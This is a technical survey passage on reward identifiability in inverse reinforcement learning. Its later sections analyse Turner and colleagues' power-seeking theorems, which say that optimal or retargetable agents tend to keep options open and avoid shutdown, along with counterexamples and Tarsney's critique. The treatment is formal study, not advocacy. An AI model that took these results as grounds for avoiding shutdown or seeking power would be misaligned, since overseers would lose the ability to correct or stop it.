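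With infinitely many states or actions, even a soft-optimal agent misses most of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability theorem to a very general class of such spaces, for runs of a fixed length and rewards that may change from step to step. They prove that two bounded rewards produce the same distribution over runs if and only if the rewards differ by shaping plus a change that the soft-optimal agent encounters with probability zero. For example, if the agent chooses a steering angle from an interval, and the bonus measures entropy relative to length on that interval, changing the reward at one exact angle does not affect its runs.

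This theorem holds for all bounded rewards. "Almost surely" refers to the agent's runs, not to a random choice of reward. The sets of probability zero are the same for all rewards because every soft-optimal policy has a positive density at every action. An observer who could see this density at every point, including those the agent never visits, could determine the reward up to shaping.

The same paper shows how quickly an observer can learn the reward from a finite number of runs. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that no combination of the features is invisible to the observer. After $n$ runs, the squared error in the estimated weights, with errors counted more heavily in directions that affect behaviour more, is proportional to $1/n$. When the transitions are deterministic and some choice of weights fits the agent exactly, the error is of order $\alpha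 d/n$ up to logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a better order.

### When the observer has the wrong model of the agent

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses its actions. People don't follow any of the standard models exactly, so it matters what happens when the assumption is false.

Boltzmann rationality, a common alternative to soft-optimality, gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $\beta > 0$. It resembles soft-optimality but uses the ordinary optimal values $Q^*$, which are calculated as if the agent will make no later mistakes and include no entropy bonus. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann-rational policy also determines every reward up to shaping and redistribution.

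Confusing the two models can reverse the conclusion. With the reward $(1,0,1)$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, the values of staying and going are 10 and 9, so a Boltzmann-rational agent stays with probability 73%. An observer who assumes the agent is soft-optimal with $\alpha=1$ puts this probability into the formula for $g$, gets about −0.18, and concludes that going is better, although $g$ is really 0.1.

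The opposite mistake is to assume that a soft-optimal agent is Boltzmann-rational. A soft-optimal agent stays more than half the time whenever $g$ is above about $-0.62\alpha$, so an observer who makes this assumption will wrongly conclude that staying is better for every reward with $g$ between about $-0.62\alpha$ and 0. These rewards fill an open slab, so the error is not confined to a negligible set.

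The observer may be unable to notice the mistake. Cao and colleagues proved that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so no amount of data from one environment can contradict the assumption that such an agent is soft-optimal.

Skalse and Abate determine exactly which mistakes are harmless. They call a model robust to a mistake if the inferred reward is equivalent to the true reward, whatever the true reward is. "Equivalent" can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies in the same order.

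- A model that assumes soft-optimality or Boltzmann rationality recovers the correct ranking if the observer is wrong only about the amount of randomness, $\alpha$ or $\beta$. No other mistake is harmless in this sense. In the three-number example, doubling the assumed $\alpha$ doubles the estimate of $g$ but leaves its sign alone.
- A model that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the correct optimal policies whenever the agent takes every action with positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. Soft-optimal agents don't always satisfy this condition, as the table of probabilities above shows.
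- A model that assumes exact optimality is robust to no mistakes at all.

The last result is less severe than it sounds, because Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness requires success for every reward. Suppose the agent is optimal but shows only one action when several tie, while the observer assumes it would show them all. The observer then misjudges the set of optimal actions only for rewards in the tie set. The observer's model is therefore not robust, but it gives the right answer for almost every reward.

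Mistakes about the discount factor are more serious. The earlier soft-optimal agent with reward $(1,0,1)$ and $\alpha=1$ leaves with probability 11.2% when $\gamma=0.9$. An observer who believes that $\gamma$ is 0.95 calculates $g\approx-0.009$ and concludes that going is slightly better, although staying is better at both discount factors. The same error occurs for all rewards close enough to $(1,0,1)$.

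Much larger errors are possible, because shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged at one discount factor can change it at another. At $\gamma=0.9$, the rewards $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,-1.8,1.2)$ differ only by shaping, so they produce the same behaviour. At $\gamma=0.95$, their normalised gaps are 0.05 and −0.05, so they favour opposite choices. A larger shaping term has the same effect when the two discount factors are closer together. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which shaping does not affect behaviour, no STARC distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, provided that actions have some effect on transitions. In the three-number example, 0.5 is the distance between a reward with a strict preference and one with a tie.

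Errors in the transition probabilities have the same consequence when rewards depend on the next state. In the three-number example, staying never leads to state 1, so the observer learns nothing about the reward for that transition. If staying leads to state 1 one time in a hundred in another environment, an unnoticed reward of 1,000 for that transition adds 10 to the average reward for staying. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the transition probabilities for a state and action change, the expected reward for taking that action in the new environment could be any number and still be consistent with the original evidence.

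Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that no continuous model of behaviour has a margin of error that is safe for all rewards. Multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by its negative gives two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders but have almost identical soft-optimal policies. But their proof uses only rewards close to zero, and they suggest excluding rewards below some minimum size.

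For soft-optimal agents, each reward that isn't pure shaping has a safe margin for error in the action probabilities. The formula $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ changes continuously with the policy, so a small enough error in these probabilities causes only a small error in the inferred ranking. As with discount factors close to one, the margin depends on the reward, and no single margin works for almost all rewards.

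## Results that hold for almost all environments

An observer who sees a soft-optimal agent in a single environment can determine the agent's reward only up to potential shaping. The shaping terms depend on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so a change to the reward that does not affect behaviour in one environment usually does in another. Several theorems therefore fix the reward and vary the environment, and their exceptions are sets of environments.

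### Two environments can be enough

Suppose an observer sees soft-optimal policies for the same reward in two environments. These have the same states and actions, but transition probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. A change to the reward leaves both policies as they were exactly when it is a shaping term in both environments, which means that there are functions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ with

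$$\phi_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)\,\phi_1(s')=\phi_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)\,\phi_2(s')\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

Constant functions always give solutions, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if there are no other solutions. They prove that two policies, one from each environment in such a pair, determine the reward up to a constant, provided some reward fits both.

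In the three-number example, a soft-optimal policy reveals $g=a-(1-\gamma)b-\gamma c$. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for its values at two discount factors. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$b-c=\frac{g_1-g_2}{\gamma_1-\gamma_2},\qquad a-c=g_1+(1-\gamma_1)(b-c).$$

For the reward $(1,0,1)$, $g$ is 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.5 at $\gamma=0.5$, so the observer correctly calculates $b-c=-1$ and $a-c=0$. Each value of $g$ restricts the reward to a plane, and the two planes meet in a line parallel to the line $a=b=c$, so only a constant shift is still unknown.

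Changing the transitions also identifies the differences $a-b$ and $a-c$. Suppose that an attempt to go succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the agent in state 0. The policy then determines $(1-\gamma)(a-b)+\gamma q(a-c)$, so two different values of $q$ are enough to find both differences. If the agent were exactly optimal, its policies in the two environments would reveal only the sign of this expression for each value of $q$.

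A second environment also lets us test the assumption that the agent is soft-optimal, which data from one environment can't refute. With ten states and four actions, a pair of policies, one for each environment, has 60 independent parameters, while a reward function has only 39, not counting an additive constant. Most pairs of policies therefore fit no common reward if the environments are value-distinguishing.

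### A rank condition, and why it almost always holds

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair refers to all possible functions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, so it is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a calculation. Let $P_{i,a}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. With $k$ actions, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

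$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P_{1,a_1} & I-\gamma_2P_{2,a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P_{1,a_k} & I-\gamma_2P_{2,a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The left half of the matrix generates the shaping terms of the first environment, and the right half those of the second. Each set is a subspace of dimension $|S|$. The rank is the dimension of their sum, which is $2|S|$ minus the dimension of their intersection. A rank of $2|S|-1$ therefore means the two subspaces share only the constants.

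The matrix for the three-number example has one row for each state-action pair:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1-\gamma_1&0&1-\gamma_2&0\\ 1&-\gamma_1&1&-\gamma_2\\ 0&1-\gamma_1&0&1-\gamma_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of its first three columns is $(1-\gamma_1)(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)$. This is nonzero whenever the discount factors differ, so the rank is 3, as required.

The same kind of determinant shows that failures are exceptional in general. Each determinant formed from $2|S|-1$ rows and columns of the matrix is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. The rank can never exceed $2|S|-1$, so the condition fails exactly where all these polynomials are zero. If the condition holds for one pair of environments, then at least one of the polynomials is not identically zero over all pairs with the same possible transitions. Its zeros form a null set, because a nonzero polynomial in one variable has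 finitely many roots, and the result for several variables follows by varying one at a time. The zeros also form a closed set, and a closed null set is nowhere dense because it contains no ball. Among pairs with the same possible transitions, identification therefore fails only on a null set that is also nowhere dense.

The result is stronger if all transitions are allowed and every state has at least two actions. Then, for any first environment, almost every second environment forms a value-distinguishing pair with it. To prove this when both have the same positive discount factor, it is enough to find one second environment that works. Suppose its transitions match the first environment's for one action, which forces $\phi_1=\phi_2$. For another action, choose a transition matrix whose difference from the first environment's has rank $|S|-1$, as is true of almost every choice. Then $\phi_1$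 must be constant.

Experimental results are consistent with this. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition matrices with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was $2\cdot18-1=35$ for all 100 random seeds. They also tested a 100-cell grid in which the agent sometimes doesn't move as intended. Two noise levels with the same discount factor were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as were two discount factors with the same noise level.

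Some pairs of environments only barely satisfy the condition. In the three-number example, if each estimate of $g$ may be wrong by up to 0.01, the error in $b-c$ is at most 0.05 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but it can reach 0.4 for 0.9 and 0.95. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest (the smallest is always zero, because of the constants). A large ratio means small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the reward.

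Errors in the transition probabilities also matter, because a tiny change can raise the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues show that if each estimated transition matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments satisfy the condition whenever the second smallest singular value of the matrix built from these estimates exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$.

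### Structured environments where identification always fails

The polynomial argument needs at least one pair of environments for which the condition holds. For some shapes there is none.

The most important case is an exogenous variable, which is a part of the state that the agent's actions don't affect. Weather, customer demand and stock prices are often modelled this way. Because the agent can't affect the weather, adding a reward bonus that depends only on the weather raises the value of every policy by the same amount. This is true in every environment where the weather is exogenous, even if the climates differ. For example, watching a farmer in many climates wouldn't reveal whether the farmer enjoys rain for its own sake. Rolland and colleagues conclude that no number of environments of this kind can identify the reward.

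The unidentified part can be large. Rolland and colleagues study a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799, but the rank for their two environments is 552, which leaves 247 unknown directions in addition to the constant.

Restricting the possible rewards can remove this ambiguity. In the same model, suppose the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The two environments then determine all three weights exactly. No unknown constant remains, because a constant reward is not a weighted sum of these features.

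One environment may also be enough if the reward is known to depend only on the state. In the three-number example this means $a=b$, so $g=\gamma(a-c)$ and a single policy determines the difference in reward between the two states. The general condition uses a matrix built by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from that of the first action and stacking the differences. Cao and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy identifies a state reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $|S|-1$. Rolland and colleagues show that if the reward also depends on the action, two discount factors in one environment are enough exactly when the same condition holds.

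For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues express this condition as a property of a graph whose nodes are the states. Two states are linked if there is some state from which the agent can choose to move to either. The condition holds if and only if the graph is connected. It fails, for instance, in an environment that alternates between day and night regardless of the agent's actions, because the agent never has a choice between a day state and a night state.

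### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

An observer may be able to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without knowing the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with two observed policies gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if observing the agent there would reveal nothing new about the reward. This too is a matrix rank condition, so the observer can check it in advance.

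One test uses a grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. The agent cannot affect the wind, so the reward is not identifiable. But once agents have been observed under four wind distributions, further observations add nothing, and the recovered reward gives the optimal policy for other wind distributions. In an investment model, two environments with small productivity shocks (standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04) are enough to predict the firm's behaviour when the standard deviation is 0.6. A reward bonus for rain is harmless here because it doesn't affect behaviour in any environment where the agent cannot control the weather, but it would matter if the agent gained that control.

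### Optimal agents in environments chosen by the observer

Earlier work considered agents that are exactly optimal, which is harder because each action gives only an inequality. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the transition probabilities and assume that rewards depend only on the state. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same set of states. For every pair of rewards, without exception, this holds if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

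The proof resembles the standard way of measuring a person's preferences with gambles. We can rescale each reward so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. Suppose two rewards agree on the best and worst states but give another state $s$ rewards of 0.3 and 0.5. We can then build an environment in which the agent in $s$ can either stay there forever or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability 0.4 and to the worst with probability 0.6. The gamble is better than staying under the first reward and worse under the second.

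The same environments give an efficient algorithm. The observer first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, and then adjusts the odds of the gambles by binary search for all the other states at once. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ with $d$ states takes on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, fewer than 30 are enough. A constant reward is an unavoidable exception, because an agent with a constant reward may behave in any way, including exactly as if it had some other reward.

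Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study an observer who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. The reward is 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. The best method that used a single maze had an error above 5 in at least one cell. After 25 mazes, an algorithm that chose each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible reduced the largest error to about 0.27, compared with about 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

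Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a known task reward to the person's unknown reward. The known reward fixes the scale, so the person's reward is identifiable up to an additive constant. The observer can use the same environment every time. In each of its states, the agent either stays or moves to a fixed reference state, and the observer varies the task reward until the agent changes its choice.

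If the observer can't choose the tasks, it may never identify the whole reward, since the same task might recur forever. But a system that acts on the person's behalf can still learn from its mistakes. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes $O(d^2\log(d/\varepsilon))$ significant mistakes over any sequence of tasks, where $\varepsilon$ is the threshold for a significant loss.

### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

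*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, by Harwood, Faustino and Altair, considers the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the reward and the policy but not the environment. It measures how much the policy reveals about the environment, which has $n$ states and $m$ actions in each state. The observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities. If the reward depends only on the state and is not constant, learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives the observer exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

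The simplest case has two states, 0 and 1, with two actions in each and a higher reward in state 1. In each state, the optimal policy chooses the action more likely to lead to state 1. Learning this policy therefore gives one bit of information about each state, or two bits in total. Two policies tie for optimal only if both actions in some state have the same chance of leading to state 1.

The general proof has four steps.

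1. For a fixed reward and discount factor, the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, and the denominator is never zero. The value is therefore a real analytic function, meaning that a power series represents it near every point.
2. The difference between the values of two policies is also analytic, and it is not zero everywhere. To see this, take a state where the policies choose different actions. Let the first policy's action there lead to the state with the highest reward, and let all other actions in all states lead to a uniformly random state. The first policy is then better.
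3. An analytic function that is not identically zero can be zero only on a null set. There are finitely many pairs of policies, so almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy.
4. Swapping the transition probabilities of two actions in a state preserves volume and also swaps the roles of the actions in the optimal policy. Each of the $m^n$ policies is therefore optimal in the same volume of environments. Learning the policy reduces the possible volume by a factor of $m^n$, which is worth $n\log_2 m$ bits.

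With ten states and four actions, the policy gives 20 bits of information about an environment with 360 free parameters. The theorem also holds for total reward over a fixed number of steps (with a minor condition when there is only one step) and for long-run average reward.

Harwood and colleagues state the uniqueness result in terms of measure, but it also holds in terms of Baire category. Discounted values are continuous in the transition probabilities, so the set of environments where two given policies tie is closed. This set is also null, and a closed null set is nowhere dense. The average reward can jump when a transition probability reaches zero, so for that case they exclude every environment that has a zero probability. The excluded environments also form a closed null set, so the exceptional set is still nowhere dense when they are added to the ties.

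The exact number of bits depends on the prior as well as on uniqueness. Step 4 works for any prior that stays the same when we relabel the actions in a single state, so the observer must start with no idea which action does what. In a maze where the observer already knows that "up" usually moves the agent up, the policy reveals less. For other priors with a density, $n\log_2 m$ is only an upper bound.

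The restriction to state rewards is also necessary. If one action always earns 1 and all others always earn 0, always taking that action is optimal in every environment, so the policy carries no information about the environment. If two actions always earn 1 and a third always earns 0, every environment has several optimal policies, even though the reward is not constant. Harwood and colleagues leave rewards that depend on actions to future work, along with randomised policies, memory and nearly optimal policies.

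### Possible worlds and the actual one

A null set of environments can contain most of the environments that people study. Deterministic environments, including the three-number example, form a null set because some of their transition probabilities are zero. Results about almost all environments therefore don't automatically apply to them, and ties between optimal policies are common in them. If an environment has ten states with two actions each, and every action leads to a state picked at random, the probability that no state has two identical actions is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. In the other 65% of these environments, at least one state has two identical actions, so every state reward has more than one optimal policy.

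One response is to fix the possible transitions and vary only their probabilities, as in the polynomial argument above. This covers a maze where moves sometimes fail, if the rank condition holds for at least one such maze. A deterministic maze has no probabilities to vary, so the condition has to be checked directly. It also has to be checked directly when the environment includes a variable the agent can't affect, such as the weather. Almost any change to the transition probabilities would give the agent some influence over the weather, but an observer can't rely on that in a world where the agent has none.

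The identification theorems also require the observer to see behavior under the same reward in at least two environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from one environment may leave ambiguities that matter in another, and that some environments are much more informative than others. In some fields, such as economics, the observer can't create new environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a fixed set of environments and develops algorithms to choose among them, so that the observer needs few demonstrations.

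Changes over time can sometimes replace a second environment. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent as its surroundings change, provided that its reward stays the same and it adapts its policy. A deadline can have a similar effect even when the surroundings don't change. Suppose that the soft-optimal agent in the three-number example has only two steps left and earns nothing afterwards. At the last step, its choice probabilities in state 0 reveal $a-b$. One step earlier, they also depend on the difference in value between the two states with one step to go:

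$$\alpha\log\big(e^{a/\alpha}+e^{b/\alpha}\big)-c=(a-c)+\alpha\log\big(1+e^{(b-a)/\alpha}\big).$$

The observer already knows the last term, so this step reveals $a-c$ and leaves only the constant unknown. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that don't change over time, when the observer knows the final reward. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, any deadline of at least $d+1$ steps is enough.

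## Majorities among permuted rewards and the power-seeking theorems

The best-known claim about "most" reward functions is that they make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down. Here "most" means only that the rewards that favour shutdown do not outnumber the others under a particular way of counting. This is not a genericity result in the sense of measure or category, because the rewards that favour shutdown usually fill an open region and so are not negligible in either sense.

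### Counting the permutations of a reward

Turner and colleagues count reward functions within orbits. A reward's orbit contains every reward function obtained by permuting its values among the states. A reward with $|S|$ different values has an orbit of size $|S|!$, while one that is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of size $|S|$.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that only the final state matters and that the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

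| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Survival is best in four of the six cases. In general, let $V_A(R)$ and $V_B(R)$ be the best values available after actions $A$ and $B$. Turner and colleagues write that $B$ is at least as good as $A$ for "most" rewards if every reward's orbit has at least as many members with $V_B>V_A$ as with $V_B<V_A$.

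This allows ties. In the three-number example, attaching rewards to states forces $a=b$, and staying is optimal when $a\ge c$. Each orbit contains $(a,c)$ and $(c,a)$, so if the two numbers differ, staying is better for one member and going is better for the other. Each option is therefore at least as good as the other for "most" rewards.

### Why the larger set of options never loses the count

Turner and colleagues study an environment in which the agent makes one irreversible choice between shutting down, entering a left room and entering a right room. Each room has two inner states that the agent can move between. The agent can stay in either state in the right room, but in only one in the left room. The right room therefore contains a copy of the left room's options, plus some more.

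Let $A$ and $B$ now denote the sets of visit distributions available after the two actions. Let $\phi$ be a permutation that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others in place. Write $\phi R$ and $\phi d$ for the reward and visit distribution after the swap. $B$ contains a copy of $A$ if $\phi A\subseteq B$, meaning that $\phi d$ belongs to $B$ for every $d$ in $A$. Swapping the states in both vectors does not change their dot product, so $\phi d\cdot\phi R=d\cdot R$.

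Now suppose $R$ makes the smaller set strictly better, so that $V_A(R)>V_B(R)$. Then

$$V_B(\phi R)\;\ge\;V_{\phi A}(\phi R)\;=\;V_A(R)\;>\;V_B(R)\;\ge\;V_{\phi A}(R)\;=\;V_A(\phi R).$$

Both weak inequalities hold because $B$ contains $\phi A$. The last equality holds because the swap is its own inverse. So $B$ is strictly better than $A$ under $\phi R$. Since $\phi$ maps different rewards to different rewards in the same orbit, at least as many members of the orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$.

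If the agent has other actions too, Turner and colleagues require that it can reach the two regions only through the two actions being compared (or actions with identical transitions). The swap can then leave the value of every other option unchanged. If the regions share no states, and $B$ has an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward, then in at least some orbits, strictly more rewards favor $B$ than favor the other region.

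The same argument works for averages over rewards, which is how Turner and colleagues define power. The power of a state $s$ is the average optimal value from it over some distribution of rewards, without the reward for being in $s$ now, and rescaled so that it stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

When rewards are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, the shutdown state has power 1/2, the mean of one draw. An inner state of the right room has power 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws. In the left room, the inner state where the agent can stay has power $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1.

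### Long-run behaviour and shutdown

Exact copies are rare when every step of a path matters, so Theorem 6.13 of Turner and colleagues considers only average-optimal policies and where they end up. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run distributions the agent can produce from its starting state. Suppose $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, and no state visited under either set is also visited under a long-run distribution outside both sets that is uniquely best for some reward. Then for most rewards, in the sense of orbits, ending up in $D$ is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up in $D'$. The reverse claim fails if $D$ also has a member outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward.

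Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state $x$ in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, most rewards make it average-optimal to end up somewhere other than $x$. If it can reach two others, the reverse claim fails.

The corollary does not imply that agents avoid entering $x$, just as a robot may cross the centre of a room without stopping there. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments that represent it as a terminal state.

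In the environment with two rooms, the agent can stay forever in any of four states, including shutdown. If all the rewards are different, shutdown can be average-optimal only when it has the highest reward of the four, so this happens in at most a quarter of the orbit. The corollary guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least as many rewards in the orbit as shutdown is.

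Randomness in the environment can easily break the symmetry. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random and the final state includes its position. A player who survives the first step then can't guarantee any particular final state, so the corollary doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues mention irregular randomness as an obstacle to using the theorem, along with partial observability and the fact that learned policies are rarely optimal.

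### When seeking power is a detour

The definition of power does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. For independent uniform rewards with $\gamma$ tending to 1, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3.

These numbers come from the following environment. Going north leads to a state $n$, where the agent can stay forever or continue to a junction. Going north-east leads straight to the junction, from which the agent can reach two other states where it can stay forever. The agent therefore has three possible destinations from $n$ and two from the junction, and the best of three uniform draws averages 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the best of two. But going north is optimal only if $n$ has the highest reward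 of the three. Otherwise the agent would spend a step in $n$ that it could have spent at a better destination.

Power is an average, so a large gain under a few rewards can outweigh a small loss under many. Here the loss is at most one unit of reward and occurs only once, whereas the gain continues forever. The example doesn't contradict Theorem 6.13, because both routes lead to the junction's two destinations. If an irreversible choice leads to two regions with no destinations in common, and one region contains a copy of the other's long-run distributions, then the larger region has at least as much power for most rewards and is at least as likely to be average-optimal.

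### How a majority differs from almost all

A majority can be exactly half, even when one set of options is strictly larger. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows this with an agent that maximises expected utility over three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities $(1/2,1/3,1/6)$. Going down offers a choice between $(1/3,1/2,1/6)$ and $(1/6,2/3,1/6)$. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down, so going down offers a copy of that lottery and one more. However, each lottery for going down beats going up exactly when the second outcome has higher utility than the first. If permuting the outcomes leaves the distribution of utilities unchanged, each direction is equally likely to be better.

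Claims that each hold for most permutations may also fail to hold together for most, unlike claims that each hold for almost all rewards. In the Pac-Man example, two thirds of the permutations make death suboptimal, and the same fraction does so for the cherry and for the apple, but no permutation makes all three suboptimal. Turner and colleagues note a related problem with their comparisons of power. The right room may have more power than the left under most rewards, and the left room more than shutdown under most rewards, without the full ranking holding under most rewards.

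A majority theorem applies to the orbit of every reward, including simple rewards that may lie in the null set that a genericity result excludes. For a constant reward the theorem holds trivially, because the orbit has only one member, which favours neither option.

Tarsney proves one result that holds for almost all utilities. Suppose that every lottery the agent could obtain in one situation lies in the interior of the set it could obtain in another. From any lottery in the smaller set, the agent in the second situation can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it does strictly better unless all outcomes have the same utility. These constant utilities form a line, which is null and nowhere dense when there are at least three outcomes. But Tarsney expects that real choices will rarely if ever satisfy the interior condition, since nearly every action closes off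 something that another leaves open. With permuted copies, which are more common, his result guarantees only that the larger set is at least as likely to be chosen.

### From counts to probabilities

Turner and Tadepalli obtain a larger majority by using several permutations instead of one. Suppose that $n$ permutations each turn every reward favouring $A$ into one favouring $B$, and that no two of these images coincide, even when they come from different rewards. Each orbit then has at least $n$ times as many members favouring $B$ as favouring $A$. In the Pac-Man example, swapping death with the cherry and swapping death with the apple gives $n=2$, which matches the four-to-two split in the table.

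Proposition F.277 of Turner's thesis turns such a count into a probability. If the rewards of different states are independent and identically distributed, and the $n$ permutations exist, then $B$ is at least as good as $A$ with probability at least $n/(n+1)$. To prove it, let $p$ be the probability that the reward strictly favours $A$. Permuting the rewards doesn't change their joint distribution, so each of the $n$ images of this event also has probability $p$. The event and its images are pairwise disjoint, so $(n+1)p\le 1$.

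Turner conjectures that the $n$-to-1 majority is enough by itself, without knowing the permutations behind it. A short averaging argument proves this for any reward distribution that is unchanged by permuting the states, even if the rewards of different states are not independent. If we draw a reward and then shuffle its values uniformly at random, its distribution stays the same and all members of its orbit are equally likely. At most one in $n+1$ members of any orbit strictly favours $A$, so the probability that the drawn reward strictly favours $A$ is at most $1/(n+1)$.

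Without that condition, the majority can reverse. Suppose the rewards for death, cherry and apple are independent normal variables with variance 1, and that the mean is 1 for death and 0 for the other two. Death is then best with probability about 63%. Turner and colleagues also define orbits for distributions, and their theorem remains true here. The orbit of this distribution has three members, one for each outcome that could have the higher mean, and survival is more likely than death to be best under two of them. But if we know that death has the higher mean, death is still more likely to be best.

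Majorities also depend on the coordinates we use for rewards, whereas null sets remain null under any smooth and smoothly invertible change of coordinates. For example, suppose we record the reward for death as the amount by which it exceeds 20, and record the other two rewards as usual. If the recorded numbers are 10, 5 and 0, death is best under all six permutations, because its actual reward is always at least 20 and the others are at most 10. Even this simple shift of coordinates changes the orbit of every reward function.

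### An orbit made of exceptions

For almost every reward, Blackwell and average optimality agree about long-run behaviour throughout the reward's orbit. Turner gives an example of an orbit where this fails. Each reward in that orbit is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can reach more states by going up than by going down.

Five states are enough to show how this works. From the start, going up leads through two states to a third, where the agent remains. Going down leads to a single state, where it also remains. The orbit has five members:

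| State with reward 1 | Blackwell-optimal direction | Average-optimal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Either | Either |
| First state above | Up | Either |
| Second state above | Up | Either |
| Final state above | Up | Up |
| State below | Down | Down |

Going up is the only Blackwell-optimal choice for three of the five rewards. Going down is average-optimal for four of the five, because a reward collected only once does not affect the long-run average. So for "most" rewards in this orbit, going up is strictly better under Blackwell optimality, while going down is at least as good under average optimality.

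The two criteria disagree for only two of these rewards, but that puts the whole orbit in the exceptional set. Because that set is null, a reward drawn from a distribution with a density almost surely lies outside this orbit, but the majority claim for average-optimal policies still applies to it. If we give the two final states slightly different rewards, the criteria no longer disagree, and whether both favour up or down can depend on which final state has the higher reward.

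### Agents that do not maximise reward

The counting argument requires little rationality from the agent. Turner and Tadepalli replace the reward with any parameter $\theta$ that influences an agent's choice and whose entries we can permute. They call a decision procedure retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes $A$ more likely than $B$ into one that makes $B$ more likely than $A$. For most parameters, again in the sense of orbits, such a procedure is at least as likely to choose $B$ as $A$.

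Maximising reward is a retargetable procedure in the Pac-Man example, and so is minimising it, since death has the lowest reward in only two of the six rows. Choosing a final state at random also qualifies, because it always gives survival a probability of 2/3. A procedure that always chooses death does not qualify. The "tendency" therefore depends partly on how many outcomes each set contains, and doesn't require the agent to value power or plan to obtain it.

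Turner and Tadepalli also analyse the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five first actions. If the player chooses the one with the highest immediate reward, in every orbit the rewards favouring the other four actions outnumber those favouring "down" by at least four to one. The same bound holds for a learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and then chooses the best, provided it has enough trials.

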